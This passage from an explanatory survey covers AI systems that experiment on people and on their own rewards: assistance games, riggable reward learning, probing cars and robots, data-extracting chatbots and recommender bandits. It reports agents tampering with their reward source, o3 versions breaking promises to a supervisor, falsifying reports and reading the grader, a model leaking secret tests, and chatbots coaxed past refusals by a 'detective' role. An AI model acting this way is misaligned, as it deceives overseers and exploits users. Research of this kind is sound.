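The assistant no longer needs to interfere if the user plays optimally, which here means making choices that tell the assistant what it needs to know. The user could look at the honest display and pick the first machine to signal a preference for GPUs or the second for CPUs, regardless of brand. This also earns 10.5. But it works only if the user and the assistant have agreed on the code beforehand, and Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible.

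Letting the person state their preferences also removes the motive. The user then takes the brand they like and tells the assistant which type they prefer, for a total of 11. The theorem assumes that messages can go in both directions, because an assistant may also interfere to pass on something only it knows. It also assumes that communicating takes no time or attention. If answering the question takes time and attention worth more than half a point to the user, the altered display is again the better option. This loss may be considerable for the assistants Emmons and colleagues had in mind, which make many decisions and would have to keep interrupting people to ask.

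An assistant that hides information isn't necessarily running a test. In another of their examples, the assistant knows which versions of a program will work on the user's machine but can't tell the user, so it removes the others from the list. In a third, the user tends to make mistakes when two options are close in value. A full manual shows how much better one option is, while a short summary shows only which one is better. The user earns slightly more on average with the summary (3.93) than with the manual (3.86). Someone who caught an assistant hiding something would therefore have to find out what it did with the user's response before concluding that it was probing.

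These proofs about ideal players show that sharing a person's goal doesn't rule out secretly experimenting on that person, but they don't show how often a real assistant would do it. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for the interference and still form accurate beliefs on average. A user who doesn't know that the display may be false can't make that allowance.

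### When asking changes the goal

In an assistance game, $\theta$ is fixed, so the machine cannot change it. Many practical methods do not guarantee this, because they treat whatever the person ends up saying or approving as the goal. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that try to maximize their reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, while still learning it.

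In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

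Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the world alone determines the goal and the agent's actions can only provide evidence about which world it is in. Formally, there must be some rule $\eta$ that gives each reward function $R$ a probability in each possible world $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, $\rho$ is the learning process, and $\xi$ holds the agent's initial probabilities for the possible worlds.

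Being unriggable is a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent's final reward function be the same on average whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can switch the reward to losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

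Armstrong and colleagues then simulated the career example on a grid of four squares by three. Money lay in one direction and a stethoscope in the other, and the agent could ask a parent by moving to that parent's square. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. Until it asked a parent, the agent weighted the two careers equally. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared this standard agent with another whose goal was defined as what the mother would say if asked, which made its learning uninfluenceable. Both agents learned by trial and error.

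| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | True reward, by the mother's answer | Comparison agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known in advance) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known in advance) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, and the parents may disagree | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
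| Unknown, but the parents always agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over to ask her because "banker" becomes its official goal only when it hears her answer. Going straight to the money would have been better for a banker than taking it after a detour, and no worse for a doctor. In the second case, the agent avoids a question whose answer it knows. Asking would reduce its estimated reward from 4.9 to at most 0.7, because it would then have to count only the doctor's reward.

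Good's theorem, that free information can't hurt a single agent, doesn't apply here because asking a question changes the payoff. An agent of this kind may question people when it has nothing to learn, avoid questions it should ask, or choose whichever person will give the most convenient answer. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem because people usually want to be able to correct a machine that has misunderstood them.

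### Testing where the reward comes from

An agent that learns from rewards may also be unsure what its designers mean to reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would investigate this, and that it might favor a different answer from the one they intended. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

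Cohen imagines a magic box with a screen that shows how good the world is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent might conclude that its reward is the number on the box, which is what the designers intended, or that it is the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so the agent can't tell from past data which is right. It could find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and it would see that its reward matched the number on the paper.

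The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The agent comes up with hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the intended hypothesis is far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. A test is cheap.
5. The agent is able to take lasting control of whatever provides its reward.

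The first four lead to the experiment, and the fifth is about what happens afterwards. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by improving the world, would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the camera hypothesis is true, and has 1,000 steps left. Even if it gives that hypothesis a probability of only 10%, the expected gain from testing it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50, and the agent gives up perhaps one step's reward to run the test. Cohen notes that the agent wouldn't run it if one hypothesis were a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards mattered.

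If the reward comes from a person's ratings, the person takes the place of the camera. An agent that only does good work can't tell whether it is rewarded for good work or for work the rater believes is good. To find out, it would have to submit work that looks good but isn't, and see how it is rated.

Designers might try to prevent this by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button to signal that the reward doesn't count. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt the amended hypothesis that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues make the strong general claim that "no observation can refute" the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people.

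The third assumption fails for some agents. A chess program, for example, would have no reason to test the theory that a computer on Earth is simulating its game, because "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler theory. The second isn't inevitable either, and Cohen has designed an agent that violates it. The fifth assumption is the most demanding. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the conclusion is that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and other resources. Someone who doubts that an AI system could do this may still accept that it would run the test.

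### When knowledge is the goal

All these agents seek information because it helps them get some other reward. Laurent Orseau, one of Armstrong's co-authors, had earlier defined knowledge-seeking agents, for which learning about the world is itself the reward. Such an agent chooses the actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In a later version, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter based the reward on how much the agent's beliefs change, so that it wouldn't spend its time watching random noise.

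A knowledge-seeking agent has little to gain from faking its own observations, because it would learn nothing from them. But it has a reason to keep provoking people for as long as their reactions teach it anything, whereas a seller usually has no reason to keep questioning a customer once no answer could change the price. Unless someone adds a penalty for harming people, that harm doesn't count against an experiment.

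Exploring everything is also dangerous for the agent. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, they proved that, under an assumption about the real environment, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The agent has to keep trying new things to be sure it isn't missing something better, and some of them may do irreversible damage. A Bayes-optimal agent isn't guaranteed to approach the best possible performance. Because it doesn't have to try everything, it may settle for an inferior option, like Rothschild's seller, but it can also avoid a dangerous one.

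### Whether trained networks behave like this

Most of these results concern agents that plan by calculating expected payoffs, but a neural network may not work that way. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the resulting network may be good at earning reward without having any internal concept of it. Such a network would have no theory about its reward to test.

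Cohen accepts that this may be true of narrow tasks. But Cohen argues that more general work requires a system to figure out what earns reward in each new situation, and that selecting for success in training will tend to produce systems that do this. Whether this has already happened is an empirical question.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the behaviour of o3, a reasoning model made by OpenAI, depended on what it believed its grader would reward. They used versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The grader was an automated process that scored the model's work during this run.

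They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI model behaved, so the copies couldn't imitate an example. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

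The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model could falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues got similar results with harmless choices of programming style. On average over 14 tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law as training went on. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

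This is good evidence against the view that a trained network never represents the source of its reward. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and on two of the four main programming tests the increase was small and uncertain. The extra training might also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. But they found the same pattern in two other models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other it was 15, compared with 2.

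Højmark and colleagues gave the models their beliefs about the grader, so the main experiment doesn't show that a model would run tests to form such beliefs. Other observations in the same paper come closer to showing this. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 looked for the grading program or read it in up to a third of attempts. The evaluation organisation METR found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. That is an experiment on the source of a reward, much like holding a piece of paper in front of the camera, although the model probed software rather than a person.

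## Laboratory studies of machines that probe people

Researchers have also built machines that probe people directly, beginning with a driverless car that edges towards the next lane. In all of these studies, the researchers either rewarded the machine for learning about people or told it to ask them questions. The results can therefore show how well probing works and how people react to it, but not whether a system in everyday use would start probing unprompted.

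### A car that tests other drivers

Robots that deal with people usually estimate what people want just by watching them, because a full plan that includes deliberate learning takes too much computation. In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) instead rewarded an autonomous car for the learning itself.

The car doesn't know whether the driver of a nearby vehicle is attentive or distracted. It holds a probability $b(\varphi)$ for each type of driver $\varphi$, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the driver steer, brake or accelerate. Entropy measures how uncertain the car is:

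$$H(b)=-\sum_{\varphi} b(\varphi)\log_2 b(\varphi).$$

With two types, this is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the car is certain. The car's reward at each step is

$$r=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\,r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The difference between the two entropies measures how much uncertainty the step removed. The term $r_{\text{goal}}$ covers the car's ordinary aims, such as avoiding collisions. Sadigh and colleagues set the weight of these aims, $\lambda$, by trial and error.

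To find an informative action, the car has to predict how each type of driver would react. Sadigh and colleagues recorded people in a driving simulator and worked out a reward function that explained how they drove, with terms for staying on the road, making progress and keeping clear of other vehicles. For the distracted type, they lowered the weight on avoiding collisions. The car's planning algorithm assumes that drivers act to maximise their reward function. To simplify the calculation, it also assumes that they know the car's next few moves. The car searches for the best short sequence of moves, makes the first one, and plans again.

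Suppose the car's model assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted, and a 90% chance that an attentive driver would slow down for a nudge, compared with 20% for a distracted one. A nudge would then remove 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the driver's type on average. Staying in lane would remove none if both types would drive on in the same way.

The car developed three tests that nobody had programmed into it. On a highway, it nudged into the other driver's lane or, when the other vehicle was behind it, braked. At an intersection, it inched forward. An attentive driver would slow down, swerve or speed up to get past, while a distracted one would carry on and come closer. The car thus identified distracted drivers by creating a hazard and detecting that they did not respond.

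Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each encountered both the probing car and a passive one that only avoided collisions and updated its estimates from what it observed. They drove with each car twice, once while paying attention and once while playing a phone game. Averaged over both cars, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's in both conditions. Once it estimated that a driver was probably distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less, or reversed to make room.

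The differences were statistically clear, but they come from repeated measurements of the same eight young adults, in a simulator with no risk of injury from a crash. Sadigh and colleagues added that probing might change a driver's style, for example by making a defensive driver aggressive after a car cuts in. They hadn't tested whether people would accept such behaviour, and wrote that people "might not always react positively to being probed".

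*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, found that probing made the car's driving more efficient as well as its estimates more accurate. The entropy reward doesn't guarantee more efficient driving, because it rewards any information about the driver, whether or not the car can use it. Later researchers have replaced it with a reward for information that improves the car's driving.

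### Finding out in order to steer

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses probing to prepare for changing what a driver does. The car chooses the actions it expects to shift its belief about the driver the most, and alternates five seconds of probing with five seconds of watching. Once its estimate is good enough, it plans how to influence the driver.

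In one simulation, a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second was following the autonomous car at 20. A passive car couldn't discover this, because a driver stuck behind a slower vehicle can't show how fast they would like to go. After 50 seconds, the passive car's estimate was 19.9 metres per second. The probing car's estimate was 23.6, above Wang and colleagues' threshold of 23 for intervening, so it slowed down and blocked the driver next to a gap in the faster lane until the driver moved over. The driver's speed rose by 20%, with some disturbance to other traffic.

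In another simulation, a lane was ending and the autonomous car had to open a gap for the driver behind. It had to estimate how much distance the driver liked to keep. The probing car estimated 48 metres and the passive car 109, while real drivers at that speed keep about 42 on average. Because the passive car made a much larger gap than necessary, the vehicles behind had to brake and accelerate more. Probing reduced the effort of braking and accelerating by 38% for the surrounding traffic and by 14% for the driver it was helping.

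Wang and colleagues used no human participants. The "driver" was a standard formula for how one car follows another, with fixed preferences and no way to represent resentment at being blocked. They describe both manoeuvres as improvements for the driver, which is plausible in these cases, but neither was made at the driver's request. The same method would also work for a car programmed to take the faster lane for itself.

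### Estimating the personalities of a crowd

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to groups. Its robot estimates three personality traits (psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism) from how people walk around one another. It relies on earlier research that linked these traits to movement in crowds, and on a neural network that predicts how a person with given traits would move. The robot samples possible paths and picks one by adding up how much it would learn about everybody in view, how well it would avoid collisions, and how much new ground it would cover. It tended to approach strangers rather than people whose traits it had already estimated confidently.

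In simulations with between 1 and 100 people, probing reduced the error in the robot's estimates by 29% on average and its remaining uncertainty by 80%. The benefit depended heavily on how crowded the space was:

| People on a circular path | Error with probing | Error without probing | Encounters with probing | Encounters without probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.46 | 2,029 | 82 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 2.72 | 11,804 | 1,690 |
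| 100 | 1.85 | 2.13 | 96,275 | 103,012 |

A robot can learn nearly as much by watching a dense crowd as by getting in people's way, because people in the crowd often bump into one another. The central bank learned from random shocks in the same way. When a person walks alone in an empty space, the robot learns little unless it gets in the way.

Ji and colleagues then recruited 20 people at a university. Each filled in a personality questionnaire and spent 160 seconds steering a dot through a crowd of dots on a screen, the way they would walk in daily life. The players didn't know that one of the other dots was the robot. The robot's estimates of their personalities correlated moderately with the questionnaire results (0.47). When Ji and colleagues reduced personality to two classes, "aggressive" and "shy", the robot classified 14 of the 20 players correctly. Guessing "aggressive" for everyone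 would have got 11 right. The game had no passive robot for comparison, so it doesn't show that the probing itself helped with real people.

A follow-up gives better evidence, though from simulated crowds, that the reactions a robot provokes can inform any onlooker, not just the robot. The same 20 people watched videos and judged the personality of a highlighted figure. They were right 82% of the time when the crowd included a probing robot and 64% when the robot was passive. With only five figures on the screen, the rates were 79% and 41%.

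After the game, 16 of the 20 players said that no other dot had behaved unacceptably, but the other four had noticed unacceptable behaviour. This result is too weak to prove that the method keeps people comfortable, although Ji and colleagues take it as proof. The researchers had toned down the robot for the game, and a dot on a screen is much less intrusive than a machine that steps into somebody's path. Players who didn't know about the robot also couldn't say how they felt about a machine assessing their personality. Ji and colleagues have since tried the game with autistic participants and found that the robot's estimates for them differed from those for other players. They hope to develop the method into an aid to diagnosis.

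Machines that talk can probe people by asking questions, but the questions also affect the behaviour being measured. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, imagines a partly automated car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to stop watching a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready". He or she may have understood the situation or may just be complying, and the conversation has used attention and time that the driver needs to take over. Feng's review of the research concludes that nobody yet knows how to tell apart behaviour that a question reveals and behaviour that it causes.

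### Chatbots rewarded for curiosity

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the car's kind of reward to language models, the programs behind chatbots. A chatbot played the teacher, and another language model played the student. Some students preferred stories and others hands-on activities, but the teacher wasn't told which kind it had. Ordinary training gave one reward at the end for the quality of the conversation, regardless of the student's preference. Wan and colleagues added a reward after every turn, based on a separate model's prediction of the student's type from the conversation so far.

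In the simplest version, the extra reward is the increase in the probability $p_t$ that this separate model gives to the student's true type. Over a conversation of $T$ turns, and ignoring discounting, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(p_{t+1}-p_t)=p_T-p_0.$$

If the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the teacher's total reward is 0.45, however long the conversation lasts. With this reward, the teacher learned to ask about the student's preferences in its first turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another language model, judged its conversations better personalised than those of an ordinarily trained teacher in 75% of comparisons.

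They were also worse conversations, winning only 40% of the comparisons on quality. A version that used the logarithm of the probability did better, winning 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 58% on quality, so learning about the user doesn't have to make the conversation worse.

Small changes to the reward produced undesirable behaviour. Wan and colleagues rewarded the teacher after every turn for the guess's accuracy instead of its improvement. A teacher whose guess has reached an accuracy of 0.95 then receives another 0.45 each time the student replies, and it learned to drag conversations out.

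Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding certainty about the student's type, whether or not the guess was correct. This is close to the reward that Sadigh and colleagues gave their car, but a teacher can influence the evidence more than a car can. The teacher treated students as if they preferred hands-on activities, even after a student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", in which the teacher tries to make the guessing model classify the student as a particular type. They mainly blame the reward for conversation quality, which did not depend on what the student wanted. The career-seeking child in Armstrong and colleagues' work had a similar incentive.

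Rewarding correct guesses solved this problem, but doing so requires knowing the right answer. Wan and colleagues knew each simulated student's type because they had assigned it, whereas a company that trains a chatbot on real customers often won't know what those customers are like. The students were also programs with one of two simple preferences, so the study can't show whether people would enjoy talking to such a teacher or find it nosy.

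### Chatbots that draw out personal information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, did test their chatbots on people. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three freely available language models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbot simply held a conversation.
- The direct chatbot asked for personal information at every turn.
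- The "user-benefits" chatbot answered the person's question first and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and assured the person that the conversation was confidential.

The models refused plain instructions to collect personal data, but complied when Zhan and colleagues gave them a role such as "detective" and described the task as building a profile. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. They learned the study's full purpose afterwards and could then withdraw their data.

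The direct and user-benefits chatbots obtained the most personal information, the reciprocal one somewhat less, and the benign one almost none. More than 90% of the people who talked to a data-seeking chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% of those who got a voluntary form promising a more personalised conversation. Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions or income. The largest of the three models obtained more information than the two smaller ones, but people also noticed more often that it asked too much.

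People distrusted the blunter designs. One person wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated", and others gave false names. Zhan and colleagues checked a sample of participants against the recruitment service's records and confirmed that 40 had given false details: 16 who had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefits one, four to the reciprocal one and three to the benign one. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one and found its questions about as relevant. None of its users reported discomfort with it, though a few found its stories artificial.

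The reciprocal chatbot fits the definition of probing best, because it offered sympathy to get answers. But people devised that strategy and wrote it into the instructions, and they also set up the comparison between the four designs in advance. The chatbots chose only their words and questions. The results suggest that if a program could choose its own strategy and counted only disclosures, it would settle on one of the blunt designs, which people noticed and resisted. If it also counted false answers and complaints as failures, it would have a reason to prefer the design that people didn't notice.

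### How well language models explore

To probe people without being instructed to, a chatbot would need the ability to work out what to try and a reason to try it. Researchers have mostly tested the ability, using games.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, adapted the board game Battleship. A "captain" looks for hidden ships on a grid of 64 squares, and on each turn either fires at a square or asks a partner, who can see the whole board, a yes-or-no question. The captain has up to 40 shots and 15 questions. If the captain thinks the answer will be "yes" with probability $p$, and the partner gets answers wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected information from a question is

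$$\mathrm{EIG}=H_b\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H_b(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. With a 10% error rate, a question that is equally likely to get either answer yields 0.53 bits, and one whose answer the captain already knows yields nothing.

Llama-4-Scout, a small model made by Meta, wasted 18.5% of its questions in this way, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wasted 14.6%. Both used nearly all the questions they were allowed, and Llama-4-Scout asked all of its questions at the start. OpenAI's stronger GPT-5 and the 42 human players asked only about eight questions per game, and few were useless. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how accurately the captain hit the ships, Llama-4-Scout scored 0.37 and GPT-5 0.72.

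Grand and colleagues then gave the weaker models some help with probability. The model suggested several questions, and a program tested each against many possible boards and picked the most informative. That alone barely improved the score, because the models didn't use the answers well. The program therefore also chose the shots and decided when to ask. It asked only if the best shot's expected chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by 0.95, was higher than the best shot's current chance. For example, it would ask if a question was expected to raise the chance from 40% to 50%, because 0.95 × 50% is 47.5%. This is a value-of-information calculation that looks one step ahead. With all three kinds of help, Llama-4-Scout's score rose to 0.76. The model beat human players in 82% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

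Unlike Battleship, ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, doesn't tell players the rules. The player sees a grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and even the goal by experimenting, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by people new to the game, and 100% means matching them on every level. The best verified score for a leading model was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

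Those scores are now out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that gives a model its observations and keeps its notes. With OpenAI's own harness, it scored 99.9%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Earlier models did poorly partly because they lost their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high once it could keep that reasoning and condense what no longer fitted in its memory. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes a model write its theory of the game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. In *Schema* (2026), this raised one model's score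 from 58.7% to 99.2% without changing the model. By late 2026, the best systems could plan and interpret experiments in an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person, if they had suitable supporting software.

AI systems are less dependable in other tests. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tested whether ten leading systems could discover the rules of an invented programming language and an invented system of logic. The systems could learn unfamiliar rules, but not reliably, and they didn't always use what they had found. A system's rank on one task did little to predict its rank on the other. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the rules change without notice, much as a person's wishes can, and agents were still poor at noticing the changes and exploring again. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that people try more varied strategies from one game to the next, while agents more often repeat what has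 worked before.

The same pattern appears when agents have to learn about one another. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), each agent had to find out which of the others were worth consulting. With only written instructions, agents often settled on a single partner and sometimes did worse than they would have by choosing at random. Most of the models were small, but even GPT-5 did better with an explicit method for exploring.

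## Recommender systems that experiment on their users

Language models still explore unevenly in games, but simpler programs have experimented on the public for well over a decade. A recommender system, the software that picks which article, video or product a person sees, has to show a new item to somebody before it can measure whether people like it. Many services use bandit algorithms for this, and several companies have published measurements of what they lose and gain by exploring.

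### How the loop works

Every visit to such a service goes through roughly the same steps:

1. The program takes in the context, meaning what it has on file about the visitor and about each item it could show.
2. It chooses an item.
3. It logs the choice, ideally along with the probability it had of making that choice.
4. It records the feedback on that item, such as a click.
5. It updates its estimates, either at once or in a batch some hours later.

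Engineers can use the logged probability to estimate how a different program would have done. Suppose each of 1,000 visitors had a 10% chance of seeing a headline, about 100 saw it, and six clicked. Engineers count each click ten times and estimate that showing the headline to everyone would have brought about 60 clicks.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied this loop to the front page of Yahoo. Editors maintained a pool of articles, and the program had to pick the one to feature. Its algorithm, LinUCB, is an upper confidence bound method that takes the visitor into account. It shows the article $a$ with the highest score

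$$\hat\theta_a\cdot x+\alpha\,s_a(x),\qquad\text{where}\quad s_a(x)=\sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}.$$

Here $x$ describes the visitor. In the simpler version it is a list of six numbers, condensed from more than a thousand facts such as age group, location and past activity on Yahoo. The weights $\hat\theta_a$ come from earlier visitors' clicks, so the first term is the predicted click rate. The matrix $A_a$ summarises which kinds of visitor have already seen the article, and $s_a(x)$ is large if few of them resembled this one. Engineers choose $\alpha$, which sets the size of this exploration bonus. Li and colleagues point out that the bonus can also be read as a reward for reducing uncertainty, so it resembles the reward that Sadigh and colleagues gave their car.

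If the program ignored differences among visitors, the bonus would be $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of times the article had appeared. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, an article with a 5% click rate after 10,000 showings would score 0.052. A newer article with a 4% click rate after 100 showings would score 0.06, so the program would show the newer article to the next visitor despite its lower click rate. If its estimated rate stayed at 4%, it would lose the lead after about 180 more showings.

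In May 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles on a random share of visits. Li and colleagues tested LinUCB by replaying records of about 36 million of these visits. If LinUCB picked the article that the visitor had seen, the visit counted and the algorithm learned from it. Otherwise they skipped the visit. LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy program that treated all visitors alike. An epsilon-greedy program with the same information about visitors as LinUCB gained 10.8%, so most of LinUCB's gain came from personalisation. Better exploration made more of a difference when data were scarce. With only 1% of the data to learn from, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles gained 20.1%, compared with 8.8% for its epsilon-greedy counterpart.

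The replay also gives an idea of how much worse recommendations are for the users being experimented on. Li and colleagues assumed that Yahoo would explore on a small "learning" group of visits and show everyone else whatever currently looked best. The learning group's click rate was 17% lower than everyone else's with the simple epsilon-greedy program and 8% lower with LinUCB.

### Why an ordinary A/B test misses the benefit

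When a company compares users who get exploration with users who don't, the first group often looks no better, or slightly worse. Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2024) investigated why in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms.

They found that the benefit spreads from one group to the other in two ways. Both groups draw on the same library, so a good video found by trying it on one group soon reaches the other. Both groups' recommendations also come from models trained on their pooled records, and a test on 1% to 5% of traffic changes those records too little to improve the models.

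To stop the first leak, Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users. They set up two groups, each with 5% of users, and each group could see only its own separate 5% of the videos. The percentages had to match, because 5% of users spread over the whole library would barely change which videos got noticed. One group had the usual system. For the other, the system reserved some places in the feed for new or little-watched videos. A video lost access to these places once it had collected a set number of positive responses. The researchers counted only the responses it received after that, so the extra exposure couldn't inflate the result.

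In the exploring group, 119.4% more videos earned over 100 positive responses within a week, and 58.5% more earned over 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the thresholds of 10,000, one million and ten million responses. The gap widened over time because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that found an audience.

This is clearly good for creators. To test whether it is also good for viewers, Su and colleagues separately hid a random share of the library from some users for four weeks. The number of people who had a satisfying visit on a given day fell roughly in proportion to the loss of videos that could find an audience, and it kept falling during the experiment. They conclude that a larger supply of such videos makes users more satisfied. That is plausible, but hiding videos isn't the reverse of discovering new ones, and they acknowledge that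 the benefit may level off. Visits were also counted as satisfying based on a prediction of how users would answer a survey. To get this evidence, Google deliberately gave some users a worse service for a month.

To prevent the second leak, the researchers trained each group's model only on that group's records. They then compared the two models in identical systems that didn't explore. The model trained on exploratory data satisfied users more and its predictions were less uncertain. Its advantage was still growing after three months.

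Finally, they applied a version of Thompson sampling to the predicted chance that a user would finish a video. They tested this in an ordinary six-week A/B test with 0.3% of traffic in each group. The exploring group responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and its number of satisfied daily users rose steadily. An ordinary test can therefore show a gain from exploration, at least when the exploration is well aimed.

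### Separating the cost from the benefit

Facebook caused an outcry in 2014 with an experiment on its users' emotions. It later ran a test that separates what users lose through exploration from what they gain from the data. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which ran on the video service Facebook Watch. For each user, the system listed creators the user had never watched but might like, based on what similar viewers watched. It chose among these creators by Thompson sampling and mixed their videos into the feed, where they made up about 6% of what the user saw.

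The researchers divided users into four groups. Half the users saw exploratory videos and half didn't. Within each half, some got recommendations from a model trained on exploratory data, and others from a model that wasn't. Both models had the same amount of training data. The test lasted four weeks, and the table compares each group with the first.

| Group | Sees exploratory videos | Model learned from exploratory data | Engagement | Strong connections with creators |
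|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Baseline | Baseline |
| 2 | Yes | No | −0.53% | +0.55% |
| 3 | No | Yes | +0.28% | No clear change |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No clear change | +3.50% |

Members of group 2 received uncertain recommendations, but nobody used their reactions to improve the model they got, so their results show the loss from exploration alone. Members of group 3 got better recommendations thanks to trials on other people, without bearing that loss themselves. For someone in group 4, the two effects should add up to a loss of about 0.25%, which was too small for the test to distinguish from zero. A company could in principle put everyone in group 3's position except the few on whom it explores. That would maximise total engagement but concentrate the loss on those few.

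Mahajan and colleagues emphasise the 3.50% increase in strong connections, which is far larger than the changes in groups 2 and 3 combined. This suggests that exploration works best when the system can follow up on what it finds. A "strong connection" means a user engaged with the same creator at least a certain number of times within a certain period. The company kept both thresholds secret and justified the measure by its correlation with later engagement. The result therefore shows that people came back to creators they had discovered, but not that they were better off for it.

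### Three newer deployments

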